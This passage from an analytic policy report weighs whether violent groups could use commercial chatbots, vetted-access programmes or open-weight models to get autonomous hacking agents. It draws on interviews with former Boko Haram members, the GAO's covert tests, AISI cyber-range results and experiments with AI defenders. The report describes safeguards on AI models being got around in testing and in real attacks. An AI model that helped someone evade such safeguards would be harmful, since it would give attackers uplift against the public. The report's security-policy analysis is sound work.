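Each of the group's factions had a dedicated AI team, which ASIS International says had between five and 20 people. Most lower-ranking fighters could not use the chatbots themselves, so they sent questions to a commander or the AI team, who asked a chatbot and sent back advice. The teams also trained commanders and managed the factions' accounts and subscriptions.

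Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives had come to teach selected commanders between 2023 and 2025. One session reportedly included 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. Former JAS members said their faction had also received training, through different jihadist contacts. A group that spreads knowledge among a team would not lose it when one member died or defected.

### How reliable the interviews are

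Evidence of this kind is rare because online propaganda reveals little about what happens inside a camp, and an AI company that sees a suspicious question may not know who is asking. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover.

DW reports that researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, found Telegram channels devoted to AI where extremists shared prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) describes work by Broekaert and Webber, who found that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly in 2025. Part of that rise may have occurred because many more people of every kind were using chatbots.

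The interviews still have the usual weaknesses of testimony. The former members were recalling events from roughly six months to three years earlier. Someone who has left an armed group may play down his own part in it, or exaggerate what he knows to a researcher who has come a long way to hear it. Juelich conducted 57 interviews, but with only 27 people. Repeat interviews can expose contradictions, but they don't add witnesses, and people who attended the same training session are not fully independent sources on it. The similar accounts from former members of two rival factions with different trainers are more reassuring.

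The best check would be the AI companies' records of prompts sent from the group's accounts, but outsiders cannot read them. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert who has proposed a centre where companies and governments could pool such information, said of the interviews in the Washington Examiner, "Sitting alone, it's not perfect," but thought they could become very valuable when combined with other intelligence.

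The former members are probably most reliable about what they saw themselves, such as whether an AI team existed and who was allowed to use a laptop. They are much less reliable about how much AI helped, because they could only compare before with after, and other things changed too. According to HSToday, Juelich thinks knowledge of AI spreads through the same routes that armed groups have long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics. The trainers who taught commanders to use chatbots may therefore have taught them other things as well. Suppose 30% of a group's operations succeeded before the trainers came and 50% afterwards, and that the trainers' other advice alone would have raised the figure to 45%. A former member would remember a gain of 20 percentage points, but AI would have contributed only five of them.

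Former members repeatedly described practical gains in both weapons and coordination, but the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The teams' existence is some evidence of these gains, because a group short of money and trained people presumably wouldn't keep such teams if they were useless. But organisations also invest in fashionable technology that does little for them, and armed groups may do the same.

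The study also says that similar training has "likely reached other affiliates" of Islamic State, because the group shares technical knowledge across its branches. This inference is reasonable, but a sample of 27 people from one country cannot confirm it.

### Asking for advice and deploying an agent

The study documents people asking chatbots for advice and then deciding and acting for themselves. HSToday, eNCA and ASIS International report no uses that involve an AI agent working alone or a break-in to a computer network.

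Small Wars Journal goes too far when it concludes that AI is "automating operational planning, organizational adaptation, and decision-making" in terrorist groups. A commander who consults a chatbot has automated very little, and in Juelich's account commanders stayed in charge and decided who could ask the questions.

In 2023 and 2024, models were still too weak at hacking to run an intrusion alone, so finding hacking agents then would have been surprising. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether Boko Haram would use one today if it could get one.

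Both factions assigned people to work on AI and paid for subscriptions. This weakens one objection to the warning, that violent groups are too disorganised or too suspicious of technology to take AI seriously. A group that already has an AI team could ask that team to try an agent.

The team might not succeed, because running a hacking agent takes different skills. One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Chatbots are often wrong, but a group that gets bad advice about a vehicle finds out when the vehicle doesn't start. If an agent wrongly reports that it has got into a network, someone must know enough about networks to notice, as the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign did. Newer agents may need less checking, but a team that is mainly skilled at asking good questions would have trouble judging whether they do.

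### The sceptical case

Before Juelich's study appeared, many terrorism researchers thought that generative AI saved terrorists effort but gave them few new abilities. Much of what a chatbot can tell a group was already online, and a lack of information is seldom the main obstacle to an ambitious attack. Al-Qaeda, for example, put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious ability to use them. A chatbot account can also leave a record that investigators may later read.

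Sceptics also point out that terrorists choose technology by practical standards. In 2007 the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman listed qualities that make a method attractive to terrorists, such as being reliable, obtainable and uncomplicated. Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism and technology, later proposed a similar list that includes being cheap and mature. Nobody has properly tested either list, but they are useful for comparing chatbots with hacking agents. A chatbot meets most of these standards. An agent may be cheap to run and easy to instruct, as ARTEX was, but it is hardly mature, and its reliability against a particular target is unknown.

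Daniel Byman and Subrahmanian make a similar argument in their July 2026 brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They write that terrorist groups are often conservative in their methods because failure is so damaging. A new method that doesn't work wastes scarce resources and embarrasses the group, and testing it beforehand gives the authorities more chances to notice. Familiar methods work well enough, and guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

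Byman and Subrahmanian accept that AI can help inexperienced people plan. They cite the case of a man accused over a 2025 bombing in Delhi who, according to an Indian charge sheet, had consulted both YouTube and ChatGPT, which makes it hard to say how much ChatGPT helped. But untrained people often fail to carry out their plans because of stress or incompetence, and AI can't replace the trust, money and experience that a complicated operation requires. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect lower-level actors to become modestly more competent, but they don't expect a dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks.

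The 80% figure is limited evidence about AI because it counts only the weapons that groups used. A bombing that a group planned with a chatbot still counts toward the 80%. The figure also counts every attack equally, even though some do far more harm than others. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a tiny fraction of that decade's terrorist incidents, but they did more harm than thousands of others. A preference for guns and bombs is good evidence about what a typical group will do next year, but much poorer evidence about the rare group that tries something else.

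#### How far Juelich's findings answer the sceptics

Her findings are good evidence against the view that jihadists have been slow to adopt AI and use it mostly for propaganda. The former commander whose words gave the study its title apparently saw no conflict between revering religious authority and relying on an algorithm. Some sceptics had suggested that a movement like his would lose standing with its supporters by doing both. Most fighters also need no internet connection if a small team puts everyone's questions to the chatbot, so poor access in some of the countries worst affected by terrorism is a weaker reason to expect little use.

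Juelich's findings do little to undermine the sceptics' view that AI has not transformed what violent groups can do. The uses she documents improve things that Boko Haram already did. Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI remained conventional, and al-Qaeda's experience suggests that a group can be interested in such weapons but far from able to acquire them. Her findings fit Byman and Subrahmanian's prediction that terrorists would adopt widely available commercial products and that the effects would be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

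Even so, cumulative effects can kill many people. Byman and Subrahmanian themselves say that small improvements matter where a capable group already carries out many attacks, and Boko Haram is such a group. According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), AI companies have concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and done relatively little about conventional ones, even though explosives have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack. Juelich's study strongly supports this criticism. It also gives reason to doubt that most violent groups would choose an autonomous hacking agent first, since they can get useful help with what they already do from an ordinary chatbot.

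The models in Juelich's study are now two or three years old. Companies say they have strengthened their safeguards since then, but several leading chatbots still produced viable attack plans in covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office in 2026. The sceptics' evidence is also ageing. They judged AI largely by what terrorists had done with chatbots, which is not enough to tell what terrorists might do with agents.

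### Cyberattacks by violent groups before AI agents

People worried about terrorist hackers long before they worried about AI. In 2009 President Obama warned that acts of terror could come from "a few key strokes on the computer". CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, lists AI-driven attacks on online services and adaptive malware among the speculated terrorist uses of AI. But as of May 2026, nobody could confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

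Violent groups have used computers in other ways. In 1998 an offshoot of the Tamil Tigers, the separatist group in Sri Lanka, flooded Sri Lankan embassies with hundreds of emails a day for about two weeks. In January 2015 hackers who called themselves the CyberCaliphate took over the Twitter and YouTube accounts of the US military's Central Command and posted messages supporting Islamic State. The takeover embarrassed the military but did not damage its networks.

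In what looked like a far more serious attack that April, hackers forced the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and put Islamic State propaganda on its website and social media pages, again in the name of the CyberCaliphate. Investigators soon suspected Russian hackers. France has since formally blamed Russian military intelligence, so a government probably carried out the most destructive cyberattack ever claimed for Islamic State.

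Later in 2015, Islamic State supporters published the personal details of about 1,300 US military and government employees and threatened to kill them. Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, had stolen the data from an American company and passed it on. A US court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. This fairly ordinary data theft served a violent aim, though Ferizi was an outsider who sympathised with the group.

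Groups that govern territory or have state support have gone further. Israel's military has repeatedly accused Hamas of spying on its soldiers through their phones, and security researchers have linked long-running espionage campaigns to Hezbollah. Both had more money and technical help than most violent groups, and their best-known operations were for gathering information.

### Why an intrusion seldom serves a group that wants visible violence

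Byman and Subrahmanian describe terrorism as a violent form of propaganda, in which fear often matters more than the tactical result. A bombing creates fear immediately, and everyone can see that it was deliberate. When a computer system fails, the public may not know for days whether an attack or a faulty update caused it. Engineers can often restore the system, and usually nobody dies.

Getting credit for an attack is also difficult. Anyone can claim responsibility for an outage, and the TV5Monde attack showed that even an attack carrying a group's name and slogans may be someone else's work. A group that had broken into a network might have to release proof to be believed, and that proof would also help investigators.

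An intrusion is also hard to schedule. The owner may fix the flaw or notice the intruder before the group is ready. In a simple calculation, the value of a method to the group is:

expected value = chance of success × value of success − cost of trying

Suppose a familiar attack works half the time and an AI agent has a 1% chance of getting into a particular organisation. Leaving costs aside, the intrusion would have to be worth 50 times as much to the group as the familiar attack (0.5 / 0.01 = 50). Few intrusions would be worth that much to a group that wants a visible act of violence.

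This comparison relies on the assumption that the group must choose between the two. That assumption is weaker for AI agents, because a failed run may cost a few hundred dollars or less, whereas a group can lose members and hiding places in a failed bombing. A group with access to a capable agent and somebody able to run it could let the agent try while its fighters carried on as before. The agent would only have to be worth the small expense and the risk of attracting attention.

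Some aims also don't depend on visibility. The most obvious is getting money, since a group can take it from almost anyone. According to Byman and Subrahmanian, many extremist organisations need money more urgently than exotic weapons. They expect AI to help mainly with fraud and deception, which don't require breaking into computer systems. They also note that terrorist groups are generally less capable than criminals who specialise in making money, so those groups would face many competitors with more experience.

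Spying is another such aim, as the records of Hamas and Hezbollah suggest. A group fighting an army wants to know what the army is doing and benefits from keeping its spying secret. Boko Haram is fighting such a war, so the argument that terrorists need publicity applies less well to it than to a small cell planning one attack in a distant city.

A state sponsor could also change a group's reasons for hacking. Byman and Subrahmanian think a government such as Iran's might use AI to support its proxies, including by helping to find weaknesses in computer systems. A sponsor may want disruption it can deny, even if the proxy would prefer a spectacular attack. Sponsors also have reason to be careful, because they usually want to avoid direct confrontation with a stronger enemy, and a group with an advanced AI system might develop abilities its sponsor never intended it to have. If the sponsor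 keeps the system and runs the operation itself, that is a state attack, even if the group claims responsibility.

Violent groups may have lacked the skill to carry out destructive cyberattacks, or they may have had little use for them. Either could explain the lack of such attacks, but a capable agent would change much more if skill was the main obstacle. The Ferizi case is some evidence that it was, since Islamic State readily used stolen data once a skilled outsider supplied it. Hamas and Hezbollah are evidence that groups had little use for destructive attacks, because they had skilled hackers and are known mainly for using them to spy. If their choices are a guide, a violent group with a capable agent would be more likely to use it for stealing information or money than for sabotage.

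## Whether a violent group could get a capable agent

The fourth condition is that a violent group can get a capable agent. It could sign up for a public AI service, join a programme that gives vetted users a less restricted model, or download an open-weight model. Former Boko Haram members said that both factions used commercial chatbots, so such a group can evidently get an ordinary account. But developers limit what users can do with an account, and in 2026 the leading developers began to withhold their models' strongest hacking abilities from most customers.

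### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it had no plans to make the model generally available. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to find and repair flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

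Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". A head start would let defenders fix flaws before attackers could find them with their own models. Anthropic also needed time to develop safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model.

Withholding a model is a stronger barrier than training it to refuse, because someone without access cannot try to get round its refusals. The barrier can still fail if somebody steals the model or an approved user misuses it, and the risk of misuse grows with the number of users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that by early June, after two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted access, Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments.

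Anthropic then offered the public Claude Fable 5, which diverted some security work elsewhere, and gave selected users Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. A product manager at Anthropic told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might also turn away legitimate security work. OpenAI had described a similar system in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Anthropic gave more defenders access to Mythos 5 in August, partly through security companies, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

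### Identity checks and vetted access

In October 2026 Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger scheme with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
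| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 |

All three levels include Mythos models. In April, even a large company could not simply sign up for one. An independent researcher with a paid account can now apply and should hear back within about two days.

Individual applicants must show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and must describe their security work. Organisations also provide their registration details. For Red Team Access, they must confirm that they run background checks and show evidence of real security work, such as professional certifications or an accreditation. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

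Anthropic bans physical damage, extortion and mass destruction of data at every level. It generally keeps records of what approved users do so it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

Anthropic has not published how often a dishonest applicant gets through these checks. A member of a violent group could pass an ID check with a valid passport, because the check doesn't show what the applicant intends. But the applicant would have to give a name and a face to a company that keeps records, which is a considerable risk for a group that needs secrecy. The lowest level is the easiest to join, and it allows people to check vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits. To join the higher levels, a group would need a convincing history as a security team. Few violent groups could produce one, although a state sponsor might.

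Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic also asks some ordinary Claude users for ID. Routine safety checks can trigger a request, as can using certain features, which Anthropic did not specify.

### Public services

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity but still released it to the public on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced hacking abilities. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI limited the public version to defensive tasks such as reviewing code, blocked it from creating exploits, and planned to give vetted users more freedom later.

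A violent group could therefore open an account and use the model that took over Zero Energy in every completed run. The group could not easily get the version that AISI tested, because AISI had switched off the hacking safeguards. Whether this route would give the group a capable agent depends almost entirely on how well those safeguards work.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on automated tests and attempts by testers inside and outside the company. This comparison doesn't show how often a determined attacker would still succeed. If OpenAI flags a user as potentially high-risk, the model can also refuse a wider range of requests that have both harmless and harmful uses.

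Earlier safeguards failed in some important cases. The hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign got past Claude Code's safeguards, and many of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study received some help with malicious work before the company banned them. The bans ended that access, which only the operator of a service can do. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, calls the safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" in a continuing contest between attack and defence, which seems a fair description of their performance against skilled attackers.

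Violent groups may have fewer skilled people, but they do try to use AI. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions Anthropic's disclosure in September that users in Yemen had tried to build missiles with its model's help. They failed, possibly because of the safeguards or because missiles are hard to build.

### The GAO's covert tests

The best public test of whether someone with an ordinary account can get help with an attack comes from the GAO, which audits government programmes for the US Congress. In spring 2026 it secretly tested the four most-used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and released the results on 18 November. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about an explosives attack meant to kill many people, and the other two to a scenario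 about an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage.

All four platforms provided information for a feasible attack in under 12 hours. The requests set off safeguards in every test, which included refusing, removing information and suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them each time with techniques the GAO calls common. They then checked the plans through research, site visits and expert interviews.

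The GAO says that the platforms combined existing material into plans within hours, which might otherwise take weeks or months. None of the information was new, so the uplift the GAO describes is mainly a saving of time. The GAO ran four tests, one on each platform, and did not run an uplift study to measure that saving.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the GAO considered a plan "feasible" if a person could probably carry it out based on the information, whether or not the attack would succeed. Investigators could not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the investigators found factual mistakes in the plans, including some about the places involved.

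The investigators succeeded in all four tests, but four is a small sample. If the true success rate were 47%, they would still succeed in all four about 5% of the time. The GAO also did not reveal which platform gave which answers, so readers cannot tell from its results which company has the best safeguards.

#### How the companies replied

All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that the GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked to improve safety with each release. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful material out of an AI system. It told the GAO that it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) adds that Anthropic objected to the comparison between models. According to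 the article, Anthropic designs its safeguards in layers because it assumes any single one can fail.

According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of 0.9%. Kevin Walsh of the GAO told FedScoop that a company he did not name had counted over 300 prompts. About a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third replies that steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh thought the safeguards had still not worked, because the investigators got what they were after.

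OpenAI's count and Walsh's conclusion can both be right. If each response had an independent 0.9% chance of falling short, then over 100 responses the chance of at least one failure would be:

1 − 0.991^100 ≈ 60%

This is only an illustration, because responses in one conversation are not really independent. But it shows why a low failure rate per response is poor evidence that a person won't get what they want. A better measure would be the share of determined users who eventually succeed. The GAO's tests come closer to measuring that, but with a sample of four.

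#### Why advice is different from hacking

The GAO tested whether chatbots would advise a person who would then have to carry out the plan alone. Neither scenario involved breaking into a computer network, and the platforms produced only text and images. The tests are much closer to what former Boko Haram members described than to the warning about autonomous hackers.

Safeguards may also perform differently against hacking. Developers treat it as a separate problem. Anthropic's vetting scheme, for example, relaxes only the hacking safeguards. An intrusion also gives the developer much more to notice than a conversation does, because the agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions over many hours. But a malicious intrusion can look a lot like an authorised security test, whereas planning a mass killing almost never has an innocent purpose. It is therefore unclear whether hacking safeguards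 are stronger or weaker than the ones the GAO tested. The GAO also tested earlier models, because it ran its tests before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

The developer of an open-weight model can't ban users or recall the model, and anyone with the files can remove its safeguards. Open-weight models also have benefits, including privacy for legitimate users and easier safety research. The main limit for a violent group is how capable these models are.

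In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with leading closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. It found that GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the higher figure less reliable because it has fewer ranges than tasks, but the ranges are a better test of whether a model can complete an intrusion.

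A shorter lag in months doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every d months, then a lag of L months means that closed models can complete tasks longer than open-weight ones can by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

With AISI's older doubling time of eight months, a lag of six to ten months puts closed models ahead of open-weight ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. With its newer estimate of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months gives a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. If both kinds of model follow the same trend, the gap in ability may not have narrowed, even with the shorter lag. A violent group would still benefit from better open-weight models, because whether it can break into a network depends on how good its own model is, not on how far that model trails the best one.

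#### Kimi K3

AISI warned in July that its estimate might not predict whether later open-weight models would match the big jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The next important test was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI examined it together with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the US standards institute NIST. CAISI (2026) gives these results, in which The Last Ones is AISI's simulated company network:

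| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench flaws with full control of the program | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. With so few attempts, the 90% interval for Kimi K3's true success rate runs from about 0.5% to 39%, so the result mainly shows that an open-weight model can complete the test at all. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone first gives it access to the network and directs it to attack.

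Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that AISI reported for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. That age gap fits the lag AISI had measured. The ExploitBench result is more reassuring, because Kimi K3 never reached the level at which an attacker can run code of their choice. It could make its way through a network with planted flaws, but it was much worse at building the most serious kind of exploit for a well-tested program.

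Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. CAISI tested the US models with some of their safeguards off, so the comparison measures only ability. For a group choosing between the public services, the practical gap would be smaller than the gap in scores, because the more capable models would often refuse.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

These results were out of date within months. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. The company released the model in October and made its files available in November. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag was about four or five months, and AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

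One of the new ranges, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance, with up-to-date machines and antivirus software. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. The difference of one run is too small to show that either model is better. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not need to jailbreak it.

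Neither model completed Zero Energy, which both Astra models had solved, so the best closed models were still clearly ahead in December. But at least one open-weight model has now largely matched the improvement that closed models made in the spring. In its July warning, AISI had left open whether that would happen soon.

### How much time restricted release buys

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and in November anyone could download a model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is probably at least as capable as Mythos Preview. If so, the restricted release gave defenders about seven months before similar abilities were available without the developer's protections.

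Seven months gives defenders useful but limited time to fix flaws. By early November, Anthropic's models had produced almost 38,000 candidate flaws in open-source software, and the company knew of 629 patches. Many of the candidates will turn out to be minor or wrong, but defenders still had much more to check and repair than they could finish in that time. Many organisations take even longer to install the repairs.

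OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If the same lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear roughly between January and April 2027, which fits the NCSC's expectation of comparable models during 2027. This estimate could easily be wrong. Astra may be too big an advance for open-weight developers to match at their usual pace, or they may decide not to publish such a model.

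Governments have little control over that decision so far. The White House has been developing a voluntary scheme to test the most advanced models before release. Officials told companies in the summer of 2026 that it would not include open-weight models, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. A voluntary American scheme might also have little influence on a Chinese developer.

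Restricted release can be worthwhile even if open-weight models catch up every time. Defenders always have the better model for some months first, and they will already have used it to help repair the software that an attacker targets with the older one. This advantage is smallest for organisations that seldom update their software, which are also the ones that a group with a second-best model would have the best chance of breaking into.

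### What a group would still need

The strongest open-weight models are far too large to run on an ordinary laptop, so a group that downloaded one would also have to buy or rent specialised computers. Buying them is expensive. Renting is cheaper, but the group would then depend on the rental company instead of the model's developer, and that company may keep payment records, enforce its own rules or respond to the police.

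The running costs are low by comparison. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long attempt at a cyber range would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives about $42 per successful run for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If that figure leaves out failed runs, and these cost the same, then with three successes in ten attempts each success would really cost:

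$42 / 0.3 = $140

A group that can afford vehicles and weapons can afford $140. But these prices come from companies that run the models for many customers, so they do not include the cost of a private set-up.

A lack of skill is probably the bigger obstacle. In AISI's tests, specialists supplied the software that turns a model into an agent, gave the agent suitable tools, chose its target and fixed problems with the set-up. A violent group would need someone who could do the same work. Even Boko Haram's AI teams are only known to have used chatbots.

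Ready-made tools such as ARTEX can replace some of this expertise, so the skill a group needs depends on the tools others publish as well as on the models.

Of the three routes, an open-weight model currently gives a violent group the best chance of getting an agent that will attempt an intrusion. Public services offer more capable models, but those models should refuse, and their developers may be watching. The vetting schemes require a history that most groups don't have. A group needs nobody's permission to use an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would still need people who can run it, and the model failed most of its attempts on a small simulated network with basic protection.

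## What limits such agents once they are in use

A violent group with a capable agent and people able to run it could still fail because the agent made mistakes or defenders stopped it. Agents' mistakes became a much smaller obstacle during 2026. Researchers know less about how well defenders would stop such agents, because most test networks have no defenders.

### The agents' own failures

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., February 2026) concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people. According to TechInformed, the report describes agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of an operation, and did not recover from simple errors until a person stepped in.

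The best closed models have since largely overcome two of these problems, at least in simulations. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, which would have been unlikely if it often lost track of its progress. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical run used 73.1 million tokens. AISI also observed that the models "built or repaired their own tools", so they could evidently recover from some errors without help.

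The effect of irrelevant commands is harder to judge. AISI's ranges measure how far an agent gets, and an agent can succeed after thousands of pointless actions. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra, which may mean it wasted less effort. Pointless actions do little to hinder an agent on an unmonitored network, but where defenders are watching, each one gives them another chance to notice it. The published results on Zero Energy don't show how much that would matter.

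In tests on *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks released in June, the leading models of the time also missed less obvious ways in, did much better in some runs than in others, struggled with long chains of steps after a break-in, and left warning signs when the network had defences. The Astra models' consistent success on Zero Energy suggests that they have largely overcome the unevenness and the trouble with long chains. It is little evidence of whether they still leave warning signs that would get them caught, because nobody was there to act on them.

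Weaker models may still have all of these problems. One such model is the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which never completed Zero Energy. A group that cannot get past the safeguards on closed models may still run into the problems on the February list.

The software around a model can also fail. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 on a training network, eight of which ended early because connections dropped or tools stopped responding. In long sessions, agents occasionally paused until the operator told them to continue. An operator needs little skill to fix either problem, but has to be monitoring the agent to notice it.

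### What test networks leave out

In a well-defended organisation, software monitors computers and network traffic and raises alerts about suspicious activity. Analysts decide which alerts matter. If they find an intruder, they can disable the account it is using, disconnect a machine or block the intruder's connection to the outside.

Most test networks leave out at least part of this. AISI's first ranges had no active defenders, and on Zero Energy nobody responded to alerts.

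People can connect several alerts that each look harmless. If an alert can end the operation, an agent can't safely try everything it thinks of. An agent that loses its account or connection may have to repeat hours of work, or may never get back in.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that defenders have a 10% chance in each hour of finding and removing an intruder, and that the hours are independent. An agent that needs 15.4 hours, the typical time on Zero Energy, would then finish with probability:

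0.9^15.4 ≈ 20%

If defenders had a 20% chance of stopping the intrusion each hour, the model's chance of success would fall to about 3%. A model that always succeeds on an undefended network could therefore fail most of the time on a defended one. These hourly chances are only illustrations, and quick intrusions leave defenders less time. At 20% an hour, defenders would stop only about half of the intrusions that take three hours, which is roughly the time the FBI gives for some intrusions with ARTEX.

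AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Other researchers have already tested AI agents against active defenders.

### Experiments with active defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 attack two simulated networks, with 6 and 30 machines, for an hour at a time. As in a capture-the-flag puzzle, they had hidden a flag on each machine, and they counted how many the attacker captured. They then repeated the attack with AI agents defending some or all of the machines. The results with Opus 4.6 on both sides were:

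| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One agent, protecting one machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 | 0 |

Protecting a single machine barely helped on the larger network, because the attacker could use other machines with the same weakness. Protecting every machine stopped the attacker completely, at a cost of between $1.31 and $63 in model fees per session.

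The zeros in the table make defence look easier than it is. The defending agents had administrator access to the machines they protected, which is realistic, but on the larger network they won by making every server unreachable, which would also have halted a real company's business. The attacker was also an older model, much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, and the paper gives only one result for each setup, so luck may have played a part.

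The defenders also seem to have won mainly by closing weaknesses early. Opus 4.6 completed its first round of protective changes in 4 to 15 minutes, whereas the attacker took 22 to 29 minutes to capture its first flag even with no defence. The experiment is therefore better evidence for repairing a network before an attack than for catching an intruder already inside it.

The researchers next used two professional training ranges designed for longer exercises. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took none of the 16 machines, though it had taken all of them when there was no defender. In a company scenario, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed and reduced the number of machines it took by 45%.

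Detecting an intruder was not enough to stop it. In the company scenario, a smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as it would have taken with no defence. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells alias2-mini, so they had a commercial reason to emphasise the tests in which it matched Opus 4.6, but none to exaggerate this failure.

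*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an earlier contest with stricter conditions, in which AI agents attacked and defended the same machines at the same time and the defenders had to keep services running. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the two sides. This suggests that defenders have a harder time when they cannot simply switch services off, but it doesn't prove the sides were equal, because a small contest can miss a real difference.

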